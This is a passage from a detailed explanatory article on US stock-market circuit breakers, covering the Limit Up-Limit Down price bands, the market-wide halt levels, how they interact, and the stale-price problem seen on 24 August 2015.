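# How single-stock price bands and market-wide trading halts fit together

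## What are single-stock price bands and market-wide halts?

A trading halt is a stop in the buying and selling of shares that an exchange imposes under rules published in advance. US exchanges have such rules for individual stocks and for the whole market. A single-stock price band sets an upper and a lower limit, a few percent either side of the stock's recent average price, and nobody may trade the stock outside those limits. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. A market-wide halt stops trading in every stock after a large one-day fall in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. It lasts 15 minutes or, after a fall of 20%, the rest of the day. Traders call both mechanisms circuit breakers.

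The exchanges jointly wrote the rules for price bands in the Limit Up-Limit Down Plan, which they can change only with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. For market-wide halts, each exchange has its own rule instead of a joint plan, but the exchanges keep these rules alike. When the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) asked to make its rule permanent, it expected the other exchanges to file "substantively identical" proposals, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021).

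A company lists its shares on one exchange, the primary listing exchange, which runs the auctions that open and close the day's trading in them. Investors can trade the same shares on more than a dozen other exchanges and on private venues. The consolidated data feed links these places by carrying the best bid (the highest price any buyer anywhere is offering), the best offer (the lowest price any seller is asking), the bands and the halt messages.

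### Price bands, step by step

The bands are based on a reference price, which is the average price of the stock's trades over the last five minutes. The two operators of the consolidated data feed, Nasdaq and the Securities Industry Automation Corporation, recalculate that average continuously. Under the current Plan, whose full text is in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), they change the reference price only when the new average differs from it by at least 1% and the existing reference price has been in force for at least 30 seconds. If nobody trades the stock for five minutes, the old reference price stays.

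In the morning there is no five-minute history to average, so the price of the opening auction normally serves as the first reference price.

The width of the band depends on the stock's tier and its previous day's closing price. Tier 1 consists of stocks in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000 (a broader index of large companies) and the more heavily traded exchange-traded products, which are funds and notes that trade like shares. Tier 2 covers nearly everything else.

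| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Last 25 minutes of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% | Tier 1 doubles to 10%; Tier 2 stays at 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% | Both double |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | Both double |

Leveraged funds, which aim to multiply the daily move of an index, have their bands multiplied by the same factor. A triple-leveraged fund priced above $3 therefore has a band of 30%.

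A Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $100 has bands at $95 and $105, or $90 and $110 after 3:35 p.m. (all times are New York times). Suppose that late in the morning a large seller appears, buyers back away, and the best offer falls to $95. The stock is now in a limit state. Trading continues, and anyone may still buy at $95, but nobody may offer the shares for less, and the feed operators stop updating the bands. If buyers take every share offered at $95 or the sellers cancel within 15 seconds, trading carries on with new bands around a new five-minute average price. If any of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the primary listing exchange must declare a single-stock pause.

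The wait is a quick way to tell a mistake from news. If a mistyped order or a brief lack of buyers leaves a stock too cheap at $95, other traders soon buy it. Bad news about the company still matters after 15 seconds, so the stock needs a new price outside the band. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) reports that more than 90% of limit states clear in less than five seconds, so most are the harmless kind.

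During the pause nobody can trade the stock, but traders can still post bids and offers. After five minutes the primary listing exchange tries to restart trading with a reopening auction, which matches waiting buy and sell orders at a single price. The bands do not apply to that auction. If the auction price is $93, that becomes the new reference price, with new bands at $88.35 and $97.65.

A pause lasts at least five minutes. The reopening auction has price limits, and if orders cannot be matched within them, the exchange extends the auction and widens the limits in steps. Since November 2017, no other venue may resume trading in the stock until the primary listing exchange has reopened it. If a technical problem prevents that exchange from running the auction, however, the feed operators publish new bands around the price limit that led to the pause, no sooner than ten minutes after the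 pause began. Those bands are three times the usual width for their first 30 seconds. If a stock is paused during the last ten minutes of the day, the exchange skips the reopening and goes to the closing auction.

Because the reference price moves, the bands limit how fast a stock can fall but not how far. If the $100 stock drops to $95 within a minute, it hits the lower band because the five-minute average has hardly moved. If it instead loses $1 a minute, with trades coming evenly, the average stays about $2.50 above the current price. The 1% condition adds at most about another dollar to that gap, so the lower band stays below the price as both fall. After twenty minutes, the stock is at $80 and has never touched a band.

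The bands can also block trades without leading to a pause. Suppose the best offer for the $100 stock is $97 but the best bid has dropped to $94. The offer is inside the bands, so there is no limit state, yet nobody can sell at $94 because the trade would be below the lower band of $95. Under the Plan, this is called a straddle state. The primary listing exchange may pause the stock if trading in it looks abnormal, but it doesn't have to. An SEC-commissioned analysis found more than 140 straddle states a day that lasted over five minutes, mostly in thinly traded, volatile stocks of small companies.

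The exchanges' committee that runs the Plan counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 single-stock pauses in 2025, so about one limit state in nine ended in a pause (LULD Plan Operating Committee, *Annual Report for 2025*, 2026). That is about 43 pauses a day in a market of more than 10,000 securities. The pauses cluster in small companies, with about 65% in Tier 2 company shares above $3. The thousand or so large companies in Tier 1 together had roughly 0.4 pauses a day, so even a handful of simultaneous pauses in large stocks is unusual.

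The band widths are a compromise, because bands that are too wide let trades go through at prices that make no sense, so that investors lose money or the exchange has to cancel the trades, while bands that are too narrow cause pauses during ordinary price discovery. Until February 2020 the bands were also double width for the first 15 minutes of the day, when prices swing most. At 9:45 a.m. they returned to normal width, and quotes that traders had not updated in time could end up at the edge of the new band. More than a fifth of all limit states and pauses came in the next five minutes. The exchanges proposed using normal widths from the opening, although their historical data suggested that limit states in the first 15 minutes could quadruple among ordinary stocks. They expected traders to adapt by quoting closer to the market. The SEC approved the proposal and asked the exchanges to check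 later whether traders had adapted.

These price bands and market-wide halts apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Overnight trading will have a separate, cruder set of bands, which the SEC approved in August in its *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The exchanges expect those bands to start on 6 December 2026.

### The market-wide halt, step by step

A market-wide halt depends only on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close, a reference price that stays fixed during the day. Price bands limit a stock's moves in both directions, but a rise in the index never triggers a market-wide halt.

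The halt has three levels. For an index that closed at 6,000 the day before, they work out as follows.

| Level | Fall | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Suppose the index falls to 5,580 at 11:00 a.m. Trading in every stock halts until 11:15. The index then climbs to 5,700 but falls to 5,580 again at 1:00 p.m. Trading continues this time because Level 1 can halt the market only once a day. A fall to 5,220 at 2:00 p.m. would halt trading for another 15 minutes, but the same fall at 3:30 p.m. would not. A fall to 4,800 at any time would close the market for the day. The market can therefore have at most two 15-minute halts and one closure in a day.

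The 3:25 p.m. cutoff leaves time for all the reopening auctions before the close. A halt that began at 3:24 would end at 3:39, with 21 minutes of the trading day left. But the cutoff also weakens protection against a late fall. From 3:35 on, the price bands for large stocks are also twice as wide, so both the single-stock and market-wide protections are looser in the last 25 minutes than at noon.

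Getting from an index value to thousands of stopped stocks takes a chain of messages. The fullest account of it is in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and several large trading firms. The chain, as it stood in 2021, runs like this:

1. At 7:00 a.m., and again at 8:00 a.m., one of the operators of the consolidated data feed calculates the three index values for the day from the previous afternoon's close and sends them to everyone who subscribes.
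2. From 9:30 a.m. S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company that owns the index, supplies a new value every second through the exchange group Cboe, and a program at the feed operator compares it with the three thresholds.
3. When the fall reaches 7%, that program sends a "Breach Level 1" message through both halves of the feed, the one for Nasdaq-listed stocks and the one for the rest.
4. Each primary listing exchange then sends a halt message for every stock it lists. There are more than 9,000 of these in all. The options exchanges, whose own rules tie them to the stock market, stop too.
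5. After 15 minutes the primary listing exchanges send a "Resume" message for every stock.

The index trips the alarm, then, but it is the listing exchanges that stop the stocks, one message for each.

After the last message, other exchanges still wait to trade a stock until they receive price bands for it, and in practice those bands come only once the primary listing exchange has reopened the stock. All stocks therefore halt together but resume individually, as each one reopens and its bands are issued. The rules on market-wide halts fix the 15 minutes but set no deadline for resuming trading after that, which they leave to each exchange's reopening procedure.

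### Where the two levels came from

Market-wide halts are more than twenty years older than single-stock price bands. On 19 October 1987, US share prices lost more than a fifth of their value. The following year, the SEC approved the first rules for stopping the whole market. *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) describes the later changes to those rules. At first, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 250 points, and for two hours if it fell 400. As an index rises, a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage drop. After October 1997, when a 4.5% drop was enough to stop trading, the SEC approved percentage triggers of 10%, 20% and 30% instead.

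Those rules were in force on 6 May 2010, the day of the "Flash Crash". That afternoon the Dow fell about 9% and then rebounded, mostly within minutes. The fall did not reach the 10% trigger. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the low came at about 2:45 p.m. and that trigger did not apply at or after 2:30 p.m. About 14% of securities fell much further than the market, and some traded for a penny before they recovered.

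A lower trigger alone would not have dealt with those. An index is an average, so one stock can collapse and barely move it. If the 500 companies in the S&P 500 all counted equally, one of them could fall to zero and lower the index by only 0.2%. Thousands of US securities are not in the index. Bands can let a price drift down a long way, as the stock that lost $1 a minute showed. If most stocks drift down together, only a comparison with the previous day's close will show how far the market has fallen. The two kinds of halt catch different kinds of fall, and regulators chose to have both.

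The exchanges first adopted a temporary trial scheme that paused trading in a single stock after its price had jumped. In April 2011 they filed the Limit Up-Limit Down Plan to replace it. The Plan improved on the earlier scheme by using price bands to block bad trades before they happen. The SEC approved the Plan as a trial on 31 May 2012, the exchanges started it on 8 April 2013, and it became permanent on 11 April 2019.

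The evidence for that last step was decent but mixed. The SEC's economists found that the bands had reduced short-lived extreme price swings compared with the earlier pauses, though the finding depended on the method they used. The exchanges counted fewer days on which they had to cancel a string of trades in the same stock. But another study by the SEC's staff found more pauses and more cancelled trades in Tier 2 stocks than under the old scheme. The SEC replied that this study covered a period when many stocks opened without a trade and so got a poor first reference price, a fault the exchanges had since fixed. That is plausible, since pauses dropped sharply after the fix, but the bands still have a better record in large stocks than in small ones.

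The present market-wide levels date from 31 May 2012, the same day as the trial of the Plan. The SEC lowered the triggers to 7%, 13% and 20%, replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500, had the thresholds recalculated every day instead of every quarter, and cut the shorter halts to 15 minutes. It said it wanted to make the halts "more meaningful in high-speed, electronic trading environments". The 7% trigger falls between two bad experiences, the 4.5% fall that stopped the market in 1997 and the 9% fall that did not stop it in 2010. The MWCB Working Group later considered a Level 1 trigger of 5% but rejected it because the industry had already lived with triggers that were too low.

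These levels were also introduced as a trial, which lasted almost ten years. No fall reached even Level 1 until March 2020. On 16 March 2022, two days before the trial was due to expire, the SEC made the NYSE's rule permanent. The exchanges must report to the SEC within six months of any market-wide halt and review the mechanism after any market fall of 5%, which is too small to trigger a halt.

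## Which halt should act first, and in what kind of fall?

A large US stock has bands 5% either side of its reference price, and Level 1 stops the whole market after a fall of 7%. The two percentages are measured from different prices, so the 5% bands do not always act before the 7% halt. In some falls, stocks do pause one by one first, with the market-wide halt as a backup in case the pauses fail, but many falls do not follow that order.

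The price bands are set around a stock's average price over the last five minutes, so they respond to fast moves, and a drop that happened ten minutes ago no longer counts. The market-wide halt depends on the total fall from the previous day's close, so a drop at 9:40 a.m. still counts in full at 3:00 p.m. If every stock jumped at once, hundreds might pause separately, but there would be no market-wide halt, because only falls can trigger one.

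### Selectivity

People expect trading halts to follow the order that electrical engineers call selectivity, in which the smallest breaker able to contain a fault acts first and larger ones act only if it fails. A short circuit in a kettle should trip the kitchen's breaker and leave the lights on in the rest of the house. To arrange this, engineers give the main breaker a higher current setting, or a longer delay, than the breakers below it. They can compare the settings because the same fault current runs through a breaker and the main breaker above it.

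In a stock market, selectivity would mean that a collapse in one company's stock stops trading in that stock alone, and that trading in the whole market halts only when single-stock pauses could not contain the fall. Halting every stock harms investors far more than pausing one.

The US rules do not coordinate the two settings. In the Plan's current text, which the SEC published in June 2026, neither the rules on bands and pauses nor the schedule of widths refers to the 7%, 13% and 20% levels. Those provisions use the S&P 500 only to identify companies that get the narrower bands. (The Plan calls its bands "market-wide" because every exchange applies them.) The market-wide rule, as the MWCB Working Group describes it, does not depend on the bands or on how many stocks have paused.

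The groups that oversee the price bands and the market-wide halts are also partly separate. The committee that runs the Plan took no part in the Working Group's review of the market-wide halts, though some of the industry advisers in the earlier stage of that review also advised on the Plan. The Working Group did examine whether one change to the price-band rules for stocks that open without a trade had harmed the market-wide halt, and concluded that it probably had not.

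So the order in which the levels act comes from arithmetic.

### Speed and starting point

Suppose every stock in the index closed yesterday at $100 and has traded at $100 for the last five minutes. They then all fall steadily by *r* dollars a minute, which is also *r* percent of yesterday's close, with trades evenly spaced. Once the fall has lasted five minutes, the prices in the five-minute window range from 5*r* dollars above the current price down to the current price, so their average is 2.5*r* dollars above the current price.

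At 0.7% a minute, the price reaches $93 after ten minutes, and Level 1 halts the market before any stock has touched its band. The average is then $94.75, only $1.75 above the price. A lower band 5% below that average would be at about $90, still $3 below the price.

If the stocks instead lose 7% in two minutes, the price reaches $95 after 86 seconds. The average has fallen only to about $99.30, too little to change the reference price, so the lower band is still at $95. Every stock enters a limit state. If sellers are still waiting 15 seconds later, every stock pauses, about 19 seconds before the index would have been down 7%. Nobody can trade below $95, so the index stays about 5% down and Level 1 does not trigger.

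Somewhere between those two speeds the order switches. In the first five minutes of a fall, only part of the window contains falling prices, and the average after *t* minutes is 100 − *rt*²/10. The band and Level 1 come into play at the same moment if the lower band is at $93 just as the price gets there:

0.95 × (100 − *rt*²/10) = 93, with *rt* = 7.

The answer is about 2.3% a minute, or 7% in three minutes. Anything faster meets the bands first.

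That calculation assumes the reference price follows the average exactly. Because of the 1% and 30-second conditions on updating it, the reference price in a falling market is usually a little too high, and so is the lower band. Prices therefore reach the band sooner, which moves the switch from three minutes to between four and four and a half, depending on where the reference price stood when the fall began.

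| Time taken to fall 7% | Average when the price reaches $93 | First to act if the reference price followed the average exactly | First to act under the actual refresh rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $94.75 | Market-wide halt | Market-wide halt |
| 5 minutes | $96.50 | Market-wide halt | Market-wide halt |
| 3½ minutes | $97.55 | Market-wide halt | Price bands |
| 2 minutes | $98.60 (if trading could continue) | Price bands | Price bands |

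All of these falls start at yesterday's close, and the starting point matters as much as the speed. If the stocks drift down to $96.50 during the morning and settle there, the lower band is at about $92.60, even with the reference price the full 1% too high. That is below the Level 1 price of $93, so the index reaches a 7% loss first, however fast the next fall is. Once the market has been steady at 3% or more below yesterday's close, then, the large-company bands can't act first in a fall that hits all stocks equally. When the market is up 2%, by contrast, the lower band is closer than Level 1. A stock at $102 has its lower band at about $97, while Level 1 is $9 away.

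Real falls are less regular than this, which can make either kind of halt likelier to come first. Some stocks always fall faster than the index. In the ten-minute fall above, a stock that dropped a little over twice as fast as the rest could touch its band before the market halted, so a few pauses in volatile stocks would be normal even in a slow fall. But the average counts each trade equally, whenever it happened, and trading usually speeds up when prices drop. Recent low prices then make up more of the average, so the bands follow the market down more closely and the market-wide halt becomes likelier to come first.

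Most smaller companies have 10% bands. If their shares fall no faster than the index, they can't reach those bands before the index has fallen 7% and triggered Level 1, however fast the market drops, because a stock that has lost 7% from a flat start is still well inside a 10% band. In practice, small companies' shares may fall further than those of large companies, but their bands are also wider.

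### A collapse in one stock

If a company loses a third of its value at noon after bad news, only the single-stock price band takes effect. If the company makes up 2% of the index, its loss lowers the index by only about 0.7%, which is too little to trigger a market-wide halt.

The S&P 500 gives larger companies more weight, so their shares move the index more. But a company that made up 8% of the index could lose half its value and lower the index by only 4%. A company that made up 7% would have to become worthless to cause a Level 1 halt by itself, because that halt requires a 7% fall in the index. While the rest of the market is calm, a fall in one stock is therefore usually far too little to halt all trading. If the index is already down 6.8%, though, a few minutes of losses in one very large stock can trigger the halt.

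### Is it a fault if the larger stop comes first?

In the slow fall, the market-wide halt acts before any single-stock pause. This order is consistent with selectivity, which calls for the smallest stop that can contain the fall. Pausing one stock would do nothing for the other 499, so here the smallest such stop is the market-wide halt.

The fast fall is harder to judge. The problem is again market-wide, yet the single-stock bands act first, in hundreds of stocks at once. This is defensible because the bands exist partly to catch what the SEC, in its 2019 order making the Plan permanent, called "momentary gaps in liquidity". A 7% drop in two minutes on a quiet day could well be such a gap. Limit states that clear in a few seconds, or five-minute pauses if they don't, might be enough and would spare the market a longer halt.

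The defence works for the limit states but is weaker for the pauses, because hundreds of simultaneous pauses amount to a piecemeal market-wide halt, with a shorter break and no common restart. Each listing exchange has to find a price for one stock while most other stocks have no current price to compare it with. If selectivity were the aim, a fall that hits everything within two minutes would call for one coordinated stop. The present rules trigger that stop only if the index falls 7%, and the bands can keep it from falling that far.

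### At the opening

Opening and closing auctions are exempt from the bands, as are reopening auctions. Without that exemption, overnight news could not move a stock by more than the width of a band. The exemption also lets the index fall more than 7% before any band takes effect.

If every stock falls overnight and opens at $92.50, the first bands are at about $87.90 and $97.10, so every stock is in the middle of its range. But the index is 7.5% below yesterday's close, and Level 1 halts the market as soon as enough stocks have opened for the index to reflect the fall. On 16 March 2020, the Level 1 halt came one second after the open.

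Stocks that open without a trade are an exception. If no buy and sell orders match in the opening auction, the exchange opens the stock by publishing quotes, and the Plan uses the previous day's close as the first reference price. For a moment, the stock's band and the market-wide halt are both measured from that close. If a small company's stock closed at $100 and is now worth about $88, its lower band starts the day at $90. Exchanges are not allowed to display offers below that price, so sellers can't go lower until trading in the stock pauses or buyers appear. The band can therefore act within seconds of the opening.

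Another difference in the minutes after an opening is that the average covers only the trades since the opening auction. In a steady fall, it is halfway between the opening price and the current one, much closer to the current price than it would be at noon. Suppose the stocks open at yesterday's close of $100 and steadily lose 7% over the first two minutes. When the price reaches $93, the average is $96.50 and the lower band has moved down to about $92.20, so Level 1 acts first. In the same fall at noon, the stocks would reach their bands first.

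The same calculation applies after a halt. If stocks reopen at $93 after Level 1, their bands reset around that price, while Level 2 remains at $87. Level 1 can halt trading only once a day, so after that halt the bands are the only automatic stop until the index is down 13%. From 3:25 p.m., they are the only automatic stop until the index is down 20%.

### When both apply to the same stock

The rules cover precedence much more fully than thresholds. A market-wide halt applies to each stock as a Regulatory Halt, the general term for a halt that the listing exchange declares for regulatory reasons. Under the Plan, the listing exchange tries to reopen a paused stock after five minutes only if it has not declared a Regulatory Halt in that stock, so a market-wide halt overrides the pause.

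For example, a stock pauses at 11:00 a.m. and would normally try to reopen at 11:05. At 11:02 the index falls 7%, so this stock and all others stay closed until at least 11:17. If the stock reopens by 11:22, the reopening price becomes its new reference price, and the band that caused the original pause has no further effect. The same applies to a stock that was in a limit state when the halt began.

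A stock can trade only when every halt that applies to it has ended, so a halt in one stock can also outlast the market-wide one. The CTA Plan governs the data feed for stocks listed outside Nasdaq. Its *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020) describes the morning after a Level 3 closure. Between 3:35 and 4:00 a.m., the listing exchanges send messages to release every stock except those still under their own regulatory halt.

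The exchanges then open as on any other day, several of them at 4:00 a.m. For the next five and a half hours, investors can trade without the regular price bands or the market-wide halt in force.

### The order of the restart

After a Level 1 or Level 2 halt, the listing exchange reopens trading first. According to the CTA Plan, Nasdaq publishes the balance of waiting buy and sell orders in its listed stocks throughout the 15-minute halt, while Cboe begins the quoting period for its own auctions five minutes before the halt ends. If a listing exchange sends a "Resume" message early, Cboe holds it until the 15 minutes are up.

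The other exchanges wait to trade a stock until its listing exchange has reopened it and new price bands are in place. This links the market-wide halt to the single-stock bands, because the stock trades without bands only in the listing exchange's auction. Rights and warrants have no bands, so for those the other exchanges wait only for the reopening. The drawback of waiting is that one slow auction keeps a stock closed everywhere.

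The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, also waits for the listing exchange to reopen a stock before letting off-exchange trading resume. But if the listing exchange has not reopened the stock within 15 minutes of the end of the halt, FINRA may allow off-exchange trading anyway, provided that at least one other exchange is already trading the stock.

It is hard to see how that condition could be met under the 2020 procedures, since the other exchanges were themselves waiting for the listing exchange. The Plan has a similar problem. If a stock has not reopened within five minutes of the end of a Regulatory Halt, its reference price is supposed to be the average of trades over the preceding five minutes, when there may have been none. For an ordinary pause, if a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening the stock, the Plan lets the feed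 operators publish new bands after ten minutes so that others can trade. That provision does not apply if the exchange has declared a Regulatory Halt, and a market-wide halt is one. A technical fault at a listing exchange would therefore be harder to work around after a market-wide halt than after a single-stock pause.

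## Can paused or unopened stocks hide a market-wide fall?

Paused or unopened stocks can hide a market-wide fall. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the S&P 500 from the latest price of each stock, so a stock that nobody can trade keeps its old price even if buyers would now pay much less. A pause or a late opening can therefore keep the index above the market's actual level. If enough large stocks stop trading at once, the 7% market-wide halt comes late or not at all, and it wasn't triggered on 24 August 2015.

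### The arithmetic of old prices

Suppose stocks making up 30% of the index's weight have not opened and still count at yesterday's close, while the other 70% are down 9%. The index then shows a fall of 0.7 × 9% = 6.3%, which is below the 7% Level 1 trigger, so trading continues. If the unopened stocks are also worth 9% less than yesterday, the market as a whole has fallen 9%, enough to trigger a Level 1 halt if the index reflected it.

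Single-stock pauses have the same effect, but it is weaker because a paused stock's last price already includes part of the fall. Suppose stocks with 60% of the index's weight have paused at 5% down, and the rest, which fell more slowly or have already reopened, are down 9%. The index is then down (0.6 × 5%) + (0.4 × 9%) = 6.6%, again too little to trigger a Level 1 halt.

In general, let *w* be the share of the index's weight that cannot trade, *f* the fall already included in those stocks' last prices, and *d* the fall in the stocks that are still trading. Then:

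fall shown by the index = *w* × *f* + (1 − *w*) × *d*

When *d* is above 7% and *f* is below 7%, a Level 1 halt is not triggered as long as *w* is greater than (*d* − 7) / (*d* − *f*).

| Fall in stocks still trading | Share of the index that hides it, if unopened | Share of the index that hides it, if paused at 5% down |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.5% | 33% |
| 9% | 22% | 50% |
| 12% | 42% | 71% |

So unopened stocks are the bigger danger. They can hide an 8% fall if they make up an eighth of the index, and a few very large companies can make up that share.

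A pause normally lasts only five minutes, so it is more likely to delay a market-wide halt than to prevent one. In the 60% example, suppose the paused stocks stopped at 11:00 and reopen at 11:05, down 9% like everything else. As they reopen, the index's loss grows from 6.6% to 9%, triggering a Level 1 market-wide halt. Trading in those stocks therefore stops for five minutes, resumes briefly, then stops for another fifteen. If the market recovers before 11:05, there is no market-wide halt.

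Paused stocks can also make a market-wide fall look larger than it is. Suppose a brief lack of buyers pushes stocks that make up 30% of the index down 10%, where they pause. If the rest then slip from 5% to 6% down, the index goes from 6.5% to 7.2% down and the market halts. By then, buyers may be willing to buy the paused stocks at only 6% below yesterday's close, but the index can't reflect that while those stocks aren't trading.

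### The morning of 24 August 2015

Share prices had fallen around the world before New York opened that Monday. Futures on the S&P 500, contracts whose price follows the index, fell to 5% below Friday's close. That was the lowest price their exchange allowed before the opening, and trading in them stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, was down more than 5%. Its price gives a running estimate of what the index should be.

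The main official account of what followed is the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*, a research note its staff published that December. Hedge Fund Alpha reprints the summary under the same title. The staff compared trading in more than 4,000 companies and 1,300 exchange-traded products with earlier control periods. SPY opened 5.2% down, fell to 7.8% down by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40. It closed 4.2% down. In the first fifteen minutes, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies traded at least 10% below Friday's close.

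Large companies fell harder than small ones. Of the 41 largest, 21 (51%) fell by 10% or more at some point in the day, compared with 30% of the other companies. In the minutes after the opening, trading volume in those 41 was more than five times normal, while the number of shares on offer or wanted near the current price was down by more than 70%. The staff concluded that much of the selling came from people who paid little attention to Friday's prices. Some of the selling was also automatic. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), the NYSE's review of the day, describes a jump in stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell at any price once a stock falls to a level the investor chose earlier.

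The S&P 500 itself showed a much smaller fall than anything based on it.

| Measure | Lowest point, compared with Friday's close |
|---|---|
| S&P 500, as published | 5.2% down |
| S&P 500 futures | 7% down |
| SPY | 7.8% down |
| SPY's holdings, at the latest trade price on any exchange | 8% down |

The gap came from how the NYSE opens its stocks. Nasdaq opens all its listed stocks electronically at 9:30. At the NYSE, a firm called a designated market maker is responsible for opening each stock and can delay the opening if orders are badly out of balance. On an average day in 2015, according to Wilson and colleagues, 98% of NYSE-listed securities were open by 9:35. On 24 August, only 54% were open by 9:40. At 9:35 that day, 38% of NYSE-listed members of the S&P 500 were open, or 53% by market value.

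Other exchanges were already trading the unopened stocks, but S&P used only trades on each stock's listing exchange, so the index included a stock at Friday's close until the NYSE opened it. The brokerage firm Themis Trading had been complaining about this since 2011, arguing that the listing exchange handled only about one trade in four. The published index was well above the prices of SPY and the futures until about 9:42, by which time the market had already recovered from its low.

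Delaying openings made sense for each NYSE stock because it gave buyers time to arrive, and the exchange's market makers put in more than six times their usual capital once they opened trading. But until a delayed stock opened, the index used to trigger market-wide halts still counted it at Friday's price.

### Would the market have halted with every stock open?

If S&P had calculated the S&P 500 from the latest trades on all exchanges, as it does now, the index would almost certainly have fallen far enough to trigger a market-wide halt. SPY holds the stocks in the index, and at those prices its holdings were down 8%, one percentage point past the 7% trigger.

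It's harder to say what would have happened if the NYSE had opened every stock promptly, because its auctions might have produced better prices than the thin trading elsewhere. The published figures allow a rough estimate. If the whole market was down 8% while the index showed 5.2%, about 35% of the index was still at Friday's close, since 0.65 × 8% = 5.2%. That fits the openings at 9:35, when 47% of the NYSE-listed members by value had not opened, provided that NYSE-listed companies made up about three-quarters of the index. (The estimate also assumes that the index and SPY's holdings reached their lows at about the same time.)

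The stocks that had opened therefore accounted for 5.2 points of decline. To reach Level 1, the other 35% had to add 1.8 points, which required an average opening fall of about 5%. Futures prices before 9:30 had implied a fall of at least that size, and the market makers were delaying these openings because the price changes and order imbalances were so large. But the extra capital that the market makers put into their auctions supported prices. A halt still looks likely, though by a smaller margin than the 8% figure suggests.

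A halt at about 9:35 would have lasted until 9:50. It would have given buyers time to arrive before the remaining NYSE stocks opened, but it would also have closed the market during the rebound.

Many professional traders expected a halt anyway. Market makers told the NYSE that they bought less that morning partly because they feared a market-wide halt, which might have left them holding shares they couldn't sell. So the market suffered some of the harm an approaching halt can cause, even though the published index never came within 1.5 percentage points of the trigger.

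### Pauses in funds

The bands led to 1,278 single-stock pauses on 24 August, compared with 39 on a typical day at the time. Of these, 1,061 were in exchange-traded products and 217 were in company stocks. Only 58 of the company pauses were in stocks that normally traded more than a million shares a day, as most S&P 500 stocks did. Paused stocks can therefore have done little to distort the index that day, and nearly all of the distortion came from late openings.

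Some of the worst falls in large companies did not trigger pauses either. Six of the 41 largest traded more than 20% below Friday's close soon after they opened, and only one paused. Part of each fall happened in the opening auction, where the bands don't apply. After the auction, the bands were twice their normal width until 9:45 and were centered on an average that included only that morning's low prices.

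Many exchange-traded products paused repeatedly. On NYSE Arca, the electronic exchange that lists most such products in the US, 302 products had a total of 999 pauses, and 79 of the 302 paused at least five times.

The usual explanation is that traders lost track of what the funds were worth. Market makers normally keep a fund's price in line with its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When many of the holdings are paused or haven't opened, market makers can't reliably compare the two prices, and the trade is hard to complete. Wilson and colleagues add that some automated trading systems probably flagged the strange prices as data errors and shut down.

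Late openings can't be the whole explanation, though. QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, holds only Nasdaq-listed stocks, all of which opened at 9:30. Nadig (2015) pointed out in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* that the SEC's note shows QQQ trading at as large a discount to its holdings as IVV, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and holds many NYSE-listed stocks.

Two studies for the SEC looked more closely at which funds paused. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) used public data on 1,569 exchange-traded funds, of which 302 paused. They blamed a surge in trading and the withdrawal of traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell. A fund was more likely to pause if its price usually moved closely with the S&P 500, and less likely if investors traded a large part of its shares each day. Together, these factors did well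 at distinguishing funds that paused from otherwise similar funds that did not. The link with the S&P 500 fits the idea that the trouble began in US shares, but a study of a single morning can't show how much each factor would matter in another crash.

The SEC also hired the consulting firm Cornerstone Research to examine 462 funds on which investors can trade options, with the results reported in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Only one of the 48 most heavily traded funds paused, compared with 23 of the 127 in the middle group and 66 of the 287 least traded. In total, 90 funds paused at least once, though the SEC's covering memo mistakenly gives 90 as the number that never paused. Fifty funds paused more than four times and one paused 11 times. Cornerstone called the work exploratory and did not try to separate the effect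 of the pauses from the conditions that caused them.

Its most useful comparison is between three funds that track the S&P 500. SPY and Vanguard's VOO stayed close to the price of S&P 500 futures. The third, IVV, departed from it sharply, and trading in it paused twice. Between the two pauses, the gap between the best bid and the best offer for IVV widened to more than 250 times its average, compared with about six times for SPY and VOO.

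### The repairs

S&P changed the index first. Themis Trading's *Phantom Indexes Finally Addressed* (2015) reported that in October 2015 S&P asked investors whether it should take prices from the consolidated data feed instead of the listing exchanges. S&P Global announced the change on 1 March 2016, and it took effect on 5 December. Since then the index has used trades from any US exchange to update stock prices during the day, but it still takes closing prices from the listing exchange.

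The halt of 16 March 2020 was a good test of the new method. According to the MWCB Working Group, the index was down 7% one second after the opening, when the vast majority of its stocks had not completed their opening auctions. The 2015 method would still have counted every unopened NYSE-listed stock at its previous closing price. Even if stocks worth half the index had opened, they would have had to fall an average of 14% to bring the index down 7%.

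But the new method helps only with unopened stocks. A single-stock pause stops trading on every exchange, so the consolidated feed has no newer price for a paused stock. In the example with 60% of the index paused at 5% down, the index would still show a 6.6% fall.

The exchanges also amended the price-band Plan. Three of the amendments addressed problems that the pauses of 24 August had exposed or worsened.

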